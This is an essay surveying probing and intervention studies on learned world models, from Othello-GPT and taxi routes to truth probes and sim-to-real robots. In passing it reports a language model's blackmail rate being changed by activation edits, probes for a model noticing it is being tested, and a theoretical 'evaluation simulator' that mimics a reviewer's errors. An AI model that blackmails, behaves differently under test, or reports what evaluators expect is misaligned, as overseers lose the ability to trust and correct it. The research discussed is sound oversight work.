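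In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), to predict the next move in games of Othello. Its input was a list of moves such as "C5, D6", with no board, colours or rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

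On new games, the random-move version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a version without games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen, so it can't have been repeating memorised games.

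They then trained probes to read from the activity whether each tile was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of tiles. The next table gives the error rates at the best layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random-move games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained column shows that a probe can get three quarters of the tiles right from a network with random weights, because those weights still preserve some information about the moves. Only the large gap in the second row is therefore good evidence that training produced a record of the board.

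To test whether the network used this record, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe read one chosen disc as the other colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes such edits to confirm that the record has a causal role, which is roughly what Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires.

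Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation for the poor linear result, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it marks a disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of tiles correctly, while one for black, white and empty reached only about 75%. Nanda and colleagues could then make a disc "mine" in a single step by adding the direction for "mine" to the activity, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can read the board even in a version with only one layer.

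A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is missing. The map network might store the table's direction relative to the robot's front, and an engineer who probes for the table's distance from the window could easily miss it.

### A board or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often has the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which all 64 tiles become readable. This happens more often as the board fills up. By then most empty tiles may be legal moves, so a simple rule such as "empty and next to an opponent's disc" might be enough. Edits to the network's representation of the board still work late in the game, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and such shortcuts.

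Some researchers think Othello-GPT works entirely by shortcuts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues that describes the network's computations as "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent model of the game. One such rule might be that C4 is a legal move if it is empty, B4 is yours and A4 is mine. Thousands of these rules, each for one stretch of one line, could cover the game.

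This reading conflicts less with the interventions than it seems to. A rule about A4 and B4 depends on who owns those tiles, so the network must represent their ownership, and editing that representation would change the rule's output, as Li and colleagues observed. The edits don't show that the network has a general rule about trapping discs that it applies everywhere on the board. A state can represent tile B4 even if the network has no such rule, but the network would need one for us to expect it to cope with a larger board.

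Vafa and colleagues ran a more demanding test by checking whether networks used the board when they learned a new task. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few labelled games, and looked at the answers for other games. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, about the same as one with no Othello training.

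They also trained networks further to draw the board. The drawings were often wrong, but a wrong drawing frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. A teleosemanticist would expect this, because the earlier training rewarded only predicting moves and so did little to favour distinguishing boards that allowed the same ones. The wrong drawings also qualify the probe results, since a probe with 99.6% accuracy per tile would get the whole board right only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent.

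Later studies have applied probes and edits to other puzzles. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer that solved 97.5% of test Sudokus and represented the grid by its rows, columns and boxes. Edits confirmed that it used these representations. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) overwrites a network's record of a Rubik's cube with that of another cube and counts how often the next move suits the new cube. The move suited the new cube more often in networks that had first learned explicitly to predict the cube's state, which suggests that they relied more on their records. Because this measure is a rate, it allows for networks that use a record only some of the time.

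In all these cases the researchers know exactly what the network ought to be tracking. Nobody has a complete list of what an assistant that summarises patients' records ought to track. Engineers can use a probe to check whether the assistant has registered the patient's age, but without an equivalent of the fixed set of 64 tiles, they can't know when they have checked everything that matters.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

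In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers had learned a street map, mainly by examining which routes the models produced and accepted. Each training example listed a taxi ride's origin and destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

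Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to show why next-step accuracy proves little. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Two very different positions may allow the same moves for many turns, so only a long series of moves will reveal the difference.

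They therefore test whole sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. They call this *compression*. If two routes lead to different situations, the model should accept the continuations that are legal in one and not in the other, which they call *distinction*. A perfect map scores 1 on both:

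| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. For the random-walk model, the drawing contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional random errors in the routes couldn't explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate gave a much cleaner drawing. Detours also caused failures. When they replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turns it rated least likely, only 66% of its routes remained valid, and at 10% only 6% did. The random-walk model handled detours far better and still produced valid routes about half the time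 when they replaced 75% of its turns.

They concluded that the models were very far from having the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk model and disagreed. For each intersection v, they averaged the model's activity over all the moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction u_v. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these directions to identify the intersection correctly at least nine times out of ten.

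They then moved the taxi inside the model. They chose two intersections, X and T, from which the destination was one turn away but in different directions. While the taxi was at X, they replaced the activity h with

h + α·u_T − β·u_X

where α and β set the strength of the edit. The model then chose the turn that leads from T to the destination in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases when they used a random intersection's direction. They found streets too. When they inserted an intersection and gave the model a turn, the direction of the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets.

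Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model makes mistakes because it sometimes loses its position on a good map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a small space, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the direction for another intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the current one. The signal is weakest on long rides that are still far from their destination. This was the case for only 0.1% of the moments on rides like those in training, but 5.4% of the moments on rides in the map-drawing test. In the compression test, the researchers could read the correct intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they checked, including 94 that failed the test. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn, the share of fully legal rides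 rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

These repairs work only in part, so the model may have problems other than losing its place. The defence also doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. For those models, the original verdict looks about right. The earlier probe had been right in more than 90% of examples for the same kinds of model, so the result depends heavily on how researchers read the models' activity and whether they count examples or intersections.

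The cleaning robot could fail in the same way. If it has a correct record of the table's position but misjudges its own, it will drive into the table, and the engineers will conclude that it doesn't know where the table is. They could find the real fault by reading both positions from the network at the moment of the collision.

Vafa and colleagues moved towards larger models by testing language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. Given the taxi result, this low score doesn't show that GPT-4 lacks a coherent picture of the seats, and outsiders can't inspect its internal activity to check. But Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Lepori and colleagues found that language models can form a representation from the text they are given and then fail to use it when a task requires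 it.

### Orbits without gravity

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of true forces and asked it for the rest. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

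F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used software to search for a formula that fit its predictions, and the software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas didn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities learned the correct law every time.

Next-step accuracy cannot detect this because a planet's path is an ellipse, and a model can continue an ellipse without representing force. Kepler predicted orbits this way before Newton explained them. The further training tests how well the model handles a new question about the same planets. A model that fails might still represent something real about orbits, such as their shape, so the result is evidence that the model lacks one particular theory of the planets, not that it lacks any representation of them.

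*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the released model's internals and found that it lacked a good map of space. The original design divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treats every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions are as unrelated as distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, a model can't compute a force that depends on distance. The internal measurement supports the conclusion drawn from this model's behaviour, whereas for the random-walk taxi model, internal measurement overturned much of the behavioural conclusion.

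Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. Given a long stretch of the orbit, the model learned to fit an ellipse, but given only the last few positions, it developed representations of force. Over short time steps, Newton's laws determine the next position from the current one and the one before. So the failure came from the design of one model and doesn't show that transformers can't learn such laws. But the results also mean that two models with excellent predictions can represent the same planets differently, depending on choices their designers made for other reasons. A large language model learns from text about thousands of subjects, and nobody chooses its inputs to suit each one.

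### Beliefs with known correct answers

The board and the street map are certain facts. To study degrees of belief, researchers can build a source of data for which they know exactly what an ideal observer should believe. Suppose a machine has three hidden states and prints one letter at each step. In state 1 it prints "a" 80% of the time, and in states 2 and 3 it prints "a" 10% of the time. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees an "a" should give the states probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the machine then stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15, the observer's belief about the new state should be 0.59, 0.205 and 0.205. In general, after a letter z the belief changes from η to

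η′ = η·T(z) / sum(η·T(z))

where row i and column j of the table T(z) give the chance that the machine, in state i, prints z and moves to state j. Dividing by the sum of the entries makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A belief about which of three hidden states a machine is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For some machines, plotting the correct belief after every possible series of letters the machine can produce gives an intricate fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a linear projection of a transformer's activity closely reproduced this fractal, although the transformer was trained only to predict the next letter. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same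 kind of geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. The training data don't include the hidden states, so these results are strong evidence that the networks keep track of how likely each state is.

This evidence still concerns what researchers can read from the activity. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds an intervention. In its experiments, the data come from interacting agents, and the transformer represents its belief about each agent in a separate part of its activity. When the researchers replaced one belief with another, the new predictions were almost as close to the ideal observer's as the transformer's normal predictions. When they mixed the two beliefs, the predictions fell in between. We would not expect such a smooth response from a network that had only memorised an output for each familiar history.

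For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states or the table T. Researchers would have to guess them, and with thousands of activities to combine, they might find a projection that fits even a wrong guess. It is also unclear what such beliefs would be about. The source of a flat-earth pamphlet includes its author, and a language model that predicts the pamphlet well needs accurate beliefs about what the author will say next. A probe might find those beliefs without showing what shape the model takes the Earth to have.

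### Truth probes in language models

Truth probes try to detect what a language model believes by reading from its activity whether a sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that one such probe failed on negated sentences, which counted against the method. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions that conclusion. It suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this with Llama models of increasing ability. For each of six topics, the researchers train a probe on affirmative sentences and test it on negated ones. They count the probe as successful if it ranks a true sentence above a false one more than half the time. This standard is low, because a probe that did so 55% of the time would meet it but be useless as a lie detector.

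The suggestion is plausible, because language models often handle negation badly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not", such as "Madrid". When a model did respond to the negation, some components suppressed "Madrid" and others promoted a favoured alternative such as "Paris". If a model processes "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" much as it processes the sentence without "not", a probe that marks both as true may be measuring the model's state correctly. Researchers should therefore first find negated sentences that the model handles well, then test the probe on those.

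A probe may also fail when the subject changes. If all its training sentences are about cities, and the false ones pair cities with the wrong country, it may learn to detect whether two names often occur together, which won't help with "seven is an even number". It may also fail because the model represents truths about numbers differently, a possibility that Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition allows for. Testing affirmative and negated sentences on the same topic can't reveal either problem. Engineers who plan to use a probe on medical records need to test it on medical records, preferably with claims that can't be judged by which words usually occur together.

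Researchers can intervene on large deployed models, and such edits have changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail. But in Othello, an altered board has a known list of legal moves, so researchers can identify every wrong prediction. If they edit a language model's state for "this customer is lying", there is no complete list of how the edit should affect a long conversation. They have to choose a few effects to test in advance, and might miss the ones that would show the state means something else. The same caution applies to probes for whether a model treats its situation as a test.

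### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

If engineers can't reliably read a model's beliefs, they might train it to report them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues examine this plan in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a fact *latent* if the developers can't observe it directly. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value the agent believes is most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful.

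*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. Rewarding correct answers therefore rewards honest ones, as long as the evaluator knows which answers are correct. The difficulty arises on questions that the evaluator would get wrong. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct and reward it for agreeing with a human reviewer. All the training examples are easy enough for the reviewer to judge correctly. One possible model reports whether the code is correct, and another predicts the reviewer's judgement. They give identical answers throughout training and differ only on code with a bug that the reviewer would miss. The paper calls the second model an *evaluation simulator*.

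The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. It also assumes that the training method is *indifferent*, meaning that it may produce any agent that performs optimally in all the training circumstances. Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, because both perform optimally in training. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If an agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent that is optimal in all circumstances will repeat them and so be dishonest. This result needs further conditions, including that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward.

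The main theorem shows only that training may go wrong, with no estimate of how often. Real training methods tend to find some solutions more easily than others, and saying whether code works might be easier or harder to learn than modelling a reviewer. The framework also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same set of variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Those assumptions simplify the problem, so dropping them probably wouldn't make honesty easier to guarantee.

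The impossibility result covers training that depends only on the agent's behavior. It doesn't rule out feedback based on internal measurements, which the paper leaves for future work. But a truth probe can run into the same ambiguity, because people label its training sentences. If all the labels are correct, "true" and "what a labeller would call true" fit them equally well, and the probe may learn either. A control task won't distinguish them, and neither will an intervention if both states would have the same effect on the model's answers. Engineers need cases in which people made mistakes that were later discovered. For example, they could take programs that passed review and later failed, and apply the probe to the sentence "this program works". If the probe marks the sentence as true for most of these programs even though the model can find the bugs, it is probably detecting the model's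 representation of what reviewers would call true.

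## Whether representations learned in a simulator survive in the physical world

Harnad (2002) points out in *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* that a robot may work perfectly in its virtual world and be helpless in the real one, because its designers failed to anticipate something about the real world when they built the virtual one. The probes and edits that worked on Othello-GPT can't rule out such a failure, because that network never left the setting in which it learned. When the cleaning robot moves from its simulator to the flat, the engineers need to find out whether its record of the table still works.

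Harnad also suspects that when a robot succeeds in the simulator but fails outside it, and its makers blame its connection to the world, the model itself is often at fault. If the map network drives into a glass table, a better camera might solve the problem. But it won't help if the network has learned to look for brown rectangles, because the glass table won't look like one in a sharper image either.

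### Five correspondence claims

Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, criticise a research method in which scientists build virtual humans and draw conclusions from them about real ones. Anyone who uses this method must either simulate every aspect of the real world or show that the missing aspects don't matter. Nobody can simulate everything, so the researcher has to defend five claims of similarity. Most of them have some counterpart for the cleaning robot:

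| What must be similar enough | Counterpart for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|
| Control structures, the mechanisms that settle what the agent does next | The same network, with the same weights, runs in the simulator and the flat |
| Environments and bodily experience | Real light, carpets and wheels differ from simulated ones |
| Personal and evolutionary histories, and what they have tuned the agent to | The physical robot inherits its training history, but all of it took place in the simulator |
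| Social and cultural contexts | People and pets move things and get in the way |
| Institutional contexts, such as norms and established practices | Almost none, though a hospital robot would have to follow rules about drugs and patients |

Kugele and colleagues illustrate the first claim with an old pocket watch. After watching its hands for a few hours, a programmer could write a few lines of code that reproduce their movements. But the program wouldn't show what happens if someone tightens the hairspring or drops the watch in water, because its mechanism is different from the watch's. The cleaning robot's mechanism stays the same when its surroundings change, so its engineers have a much better starting point than someone who studies virtual humans.

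Even so, a network with identical weights may rely on different parts of itself in the physical world. In a dim hallway, the units that hold the map might receive no usable input, and a reflex that hardly mattered in training might steer the robot instead. Engineers can reduce some differences between the simulator and the robot by adapting the body to the network. In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (2021), researchers ran simulator-trained agents on physical robots without retraining. A separate layer handled fine motor control, so the agents could still choose from the same fixed set of movements as in the simulator.

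Roboticists disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. Kugele and colleagues cite a survey of 82 roboticists, in which many saw a significant "reality gap" and some considered simulation infeasible for testing their robots. Brooks, whom Smart quotes in *Minds in the Matrix*, wanted researchers to build complete systems and run them in the real world, because he thought anything less made it easy for researchers to delude themselves. Smart thinks people often overstate the problem. Engineers designing a robot to explore the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa, for example, would also face a gap if they tested it in water on Earth, and a good simulation of Europa might be the better test.

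His point also applies to real flats. A robot that has learned in one can fail in the next if the next has glass doors. An attribution that holds in one place, real or virtual, therefore holds in another only if both share the features it depends on.

### Maps in the memories of blind agents

Before asking whether a map survives the move to the physical world, the engineers need a reason to think a network would form one. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained networks to reach a point in virtual copies of real houses. A typical goal was five metres north and two metres west of the start. The agents had no camera or touch sensor. They received only the goal's coordinates and how far they had travelled and turned. At each step they could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. Their memory was a list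 of numbers that the network updated at every step, and nothing in its design resembled a map.

In unfamiliar houses, the agents stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 95.1% of runs. Their path efficiency was 62.9%. This measure divides the shortest path's length by that of the agent's path, and counts a failed run as zero. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets reached only 46%, even though Wijmans and colleagues told it which way to turn at each wall. Agents without a memory almost never arrived. Performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand past steps, in which an agent covered 89 metres on average.

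Training conditions made a large difference. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths. Like a route network, it succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one.

To read a map from the memory of an agent that had learned in many houses, researchers trained a separate network to draw the floor plan around the agent's path, marking free space. The area shared by the drawn and true plans was 32.5% of the area covered by at least one of them, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network led along the same path. Training therefore added information about the layout, but the maps were still rough. Some of the detail came from the network that drew them, which had learned what houses usually look like. If an agent had followed one wall, the drawing often included a second wall parallel to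 it, as in a corridor.

Wijmans and colleagues then tested whether the memory was useful. After an agent found its way from one point to another, they copied its memory into a second blind agent and sent that agent on the same trip. The second agent skipped the first one's detours and reached 85.0% efficiency. It did equally well in the opposite direction, which a memorised list of turns wouldn't easily explain. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, were 13 percentage points less efficient.

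But the second agent had learned to navigate with such memories during its own training. Its success shows that the memory contains usable information about the house, but not that the first agent used that information in the same way. The first agent did worse when Wijmans and colleagues shortened its memory, but this removes everything it has stored about its earlier steps, not just the map. A more specific test would edit the memory to change the position of one wall and check whether the agent goes around the wall's new position.

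All these results come from simulation, where the agents received an exact report of their own movement. They needed this report to notice walls. An agent that tries to go forward and travels less than 25 centimetres has probably hit something, and a linear probe could read such collisions from the agent's memory with 98% accuracy. On a real carpet, a slipping wheel would also shorten the movement, which would look like a collision. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study noise in the agents' movements.

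They also looked for maps in agents with a depth camera and found no convincing evidence of any. They suspect that a network learns to build a map only if the task has no easier solution. The cleaning robot has a camera, so its training may never have required a map. The engineers should check whether the robot has a map before they ask whether that map survives in the physical world.

### The same networks in a simulator and on a robot

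In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared nine navigation networks in a laboratory and in a virtual copy of it. All nine had learned only in simulations of other buildings. The researchers arranged obstacles in the laboratory in three ways, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, and gave every network the same trips in both versions. The networks completed 405 runs in the simulator and 405 on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot.

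They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed. If sᵢ is network i's score in the simulator, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages, their measure is

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

This is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. With the settings of a 2019 public competition, nearly all the networks succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely.

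| Comparison of simulator and robot | Competition settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of networks in the opposite order | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

One reason for the low correlation was a flaw in the simulator. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, whereas the physical robot, LoCoBot, stops. Some networks learned to exploit the sliding by pushing into walls to get round obstacles. The simulator measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line went through a wall, so a measured path could be shorter than the shortest real path.

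Kadian and colleagues tried different settings and found that the correlations were highest with sliding switched off and no noise in the robot's movements. The tuning changed only the simulator in which they tested the networks, so it made the simulator a better predictor of which networks would do well but didn't improve the robot's driving. They also chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine networks, so the correlation might be lower for new ones. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the networks succeed as often on the robot as in the simulator. If every network reached its goal half as often on the robot, the correlation would still be 1.

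They write that networks that rely on sliding fail disastrously in the real world, but their own figures are less dramatic. The three networks that had trained with sliding allowed had an average path efficiency of 0.58 to 0.64 on the robot. The other six ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. (Those six had also trained with noisy movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.)

The physical half of the experiment was simplified too. The obstacles were tall cardboard boxes, because tables and chairs have only narrow legs at the height of the robot's laser scanner. The robot could locate itself to within about 7 centimetres with the scanner, but using only wheel readings and motion sensors, its average error was about 40 centimetres, twice the distance that counted as reaching the goal. A blind agent that had to rely on such readings might therefore map things in the wrong place,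 even if it had learned to build maps well.

More recent results for robot arms are encouraging. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between robot policies' scores on a simulated benchmark and their results in 752 real trials of picking up objects. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. So a simulator can be a good guide to which system will do best at a familiar task.

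None of these correlations shows what the networks represent. A network that slides round corners may represent the wall's position very accurately, since it has to find the wall to slide along it. Its mistake may be about what happens on contact with the wall.

### Reading and steering robot models

Many current robots run *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers have started to probe these models as they probed Othello-GPT. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained probes on each of 33 layers of OpenVLA to predict whether statements about the robot and its surroundings were true. Of these statements, 224 were about objects, such as whether one was to the left of another or a container was open, and 12 were about the robot's actions, such as whether it had grasped something. *Observing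 and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that linear probes can extract spatial relations between objects. Such relations are much closer to "the table is by the window" than the angle of a gripper is.

Buurmeijer and colleagues compared models on data from a simulator and from physical robots. They used linear probes to read the position and orientation of the robot's gripper, and the movement the model was about to command. The probes recovered position well, with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00 across four models. Scores for position and orientation were about the same on simulated and real data, but scores for commanded movements were roughly a third lower on one of the real datasets than in the simulator. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that models trained on scripted simulator demonstrations learn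 a more rigid link between position and movement. They add that human operators' commands are noisier, which alone would lower the score.

The comparison used separately trained versions of the models for the simulator and the physical robots, so it shows that two networks contain similar information about position, not whether one network's representations survive the move. Some of the models also receive measurements of the robot's own body as input, so a probe that recovers the gripper's position may only be recovering that input. OpenVLA's results are more informative because it receives a single image and no such measurements.

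Buurmeijer and colleagues also changed the internal states while the robot was working. At each step, they made the smallest change that brought a probe's reading into a chosen range. The next table shows how often the robot did what they wanted:

| Preferred behaviour | Where | Unchanged model | Different instruction | Changed internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | Simulator | 28% | 40% | 73% |
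| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | Physical robot | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | Physical robot | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | Physical robot | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The simulated figures come from 100 runs and the physical ones from 50 runs per task. The physical results show that interventions on internal states can work on a real robot while it deals with real objects and the consequences of its own movements.

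It is less clear what the intervention changed. The probe for the blender task predicted which object the robot would pick up, so it may have found something more like an intention than a belief. Pushing that state towards "banana" could make the robot reach for the banana without changing its representation of the fork. To test a belief, engineers would have to change the banana's location in the model's representation and see whether the gripper goes to the new location.

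Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out another limitation. Existing probes read how things are now, but a robot's decisions often depend on how they will be after it acts. Let x be the physical state, u a planned series of movements, and F_u(x) the state to which those movements lead. If ψ is a quantity such as the height of a cup, Jeong and colleagues look for a probe that satisfies

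ψ(F_u(x)) = ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩

Here λ(x) is the network's activity, γ(u) is a list of weights that depends on the planned movements, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, this one uses different weights for different plans, so it can predict that the cup will rise if the gripper lifts it and stay put if the gripper opens.

Jeong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the robot moves, a representation can satisfy this equation to any desired accuracy. The proof doesn't show that any trained model has such a representation. They also tested a trained model, OpenVLA-OFT, and found that linear probes and linear steering did about as well as more flexible methods.

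A probe of this kind could expose the fault in a network that has learned to slide. An ordinary probe might show that the network represents the wall's position correctly in both the simulator and the laboratory. But a probe for the robot's position after one more second of driving forward might show that the network predicts it will be round the corner. Engineers would then know that they need to correct the network's predictions about collisions but not its map.

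### Four possible outcomes of the move

The engineers can measure two things before and after they install the network in the physical robot. One is performance, such as how often the robot cleans the floor without hitting the table. The other is the record of the table's position. The record carries over if the same internal state still varies with the table's position in the flat, and if changing that state still changes the commands to the wheels as it did in the simulator. The four views draw different conclusions from the possible results:

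| What carries over | Harnad's view | Virtual realism | Interpretationism | Representationalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and record | The robot now deals with actual tables, but this doesn't show that it had beliefs in the simulator | The beliefs from training concern structure that the flat shares | The attribution holds in the flat | The record is a good candidate for a belief in the flat |
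| Performance only | The skill counts, whatever produces it | The robot may have had real beliefs about virtual tables, but now succeeds without them | The attribution holds if it also predicts what the robot does after a disturbance | That belief hasn't carried over |
| Record only | A record without the skill grounds nothing | Part of what the robot believed is true of the flat and part is false | The simple attribution fails, but adding a false belief may rescue it | The belief may have survived, with a fault elsewhere |
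| Neither | The robot is helpless, as Harnad warned | The beliefs may still have been true in the simulator | The attribution holds only in the simulator | The robot has no such belief in the flat |

Suppose that glare from a window erases the map network's record of the table, but a reflex still turns the robot away whenever a table leg fills the image. The robot still performs as it did in the simulator, but without the record. An interpretationist who has watched only ordinary cleaning will say that the robot still believes the table is there, and a representationalist will disagree. If the robot then backs into the table with its camera facing away, both will deny that it has the belief. If it avoids the table, the representationalist should suspect that the network contains a second record that the engineers' probe doesn't detect.

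The sliding networks suggest how the record might carry over even if the performance does not. An interpretationist can say that such a robot knows where the table is but falsely believes that it can slide along the edge. This belief would explain the first collision, and it also predicts that the robot will push into walls and cupboards at a shallow angle and take short cuts past corners that are too tight. If the robot does these things, it is useful to attribute the false belief to it. The representationalist can accept the same description, provided that the network contains a state that stands for what happens on contact.

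If the performance and the record both survive in the physical world, the engineers have good reason to expect the robot to cope when someone moves a table. They still can't tell whether the state is about virtual tables, wooden tables or obstacles in general, because its content may depend on its surroundings or on the job training selected it for. If neither survives, they should first rule out a simple fault such as a smeared lens.

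In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring both performance and representations in a single network. They took a navigation network trained in a simulator, ran it on a physical robot for 262 episodes, and compared its success in the two settings. They also decoded maps of free space from its memory in both settings. They found no evidence of correct long-term plans in that memory, so even a network that keeps a map may not use it to plan a whole route.

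Janny and colleagues also set the physical robot's memory to zero. This goes a step beyond decoding, but it can't show that the map in particular guides the robot, because it erases the map along with whatever else the network had stored, such as its recent movements. None of the other robot studies described here follows a single network from simulator to robot and edits its record of one object in both places.

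The engineers could run that experiment with existing methods. They would scan the real flat to make a virtual copy, as Kadian and colleagues did with their laboratory, and train a probe for the table's position in the copy. They would then test the same probe in the real flat. In both places, they would shift the network's record of the table's position by half a metre and compare the robot's paths. If the old probe fails in the real flat, they should also train a new one there, because real images may change the network's activity enough to make the old probe inaccurate even if the network still records the table's position.

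## What a language model takes to be real in a staged scenario

The cleaning robot's network cannot represent the difference between a simulated table and a real one. A language model has learned from many descriptions of simulations, tests and novels, so it can treat its input as any of these.

### The blackmail experiment

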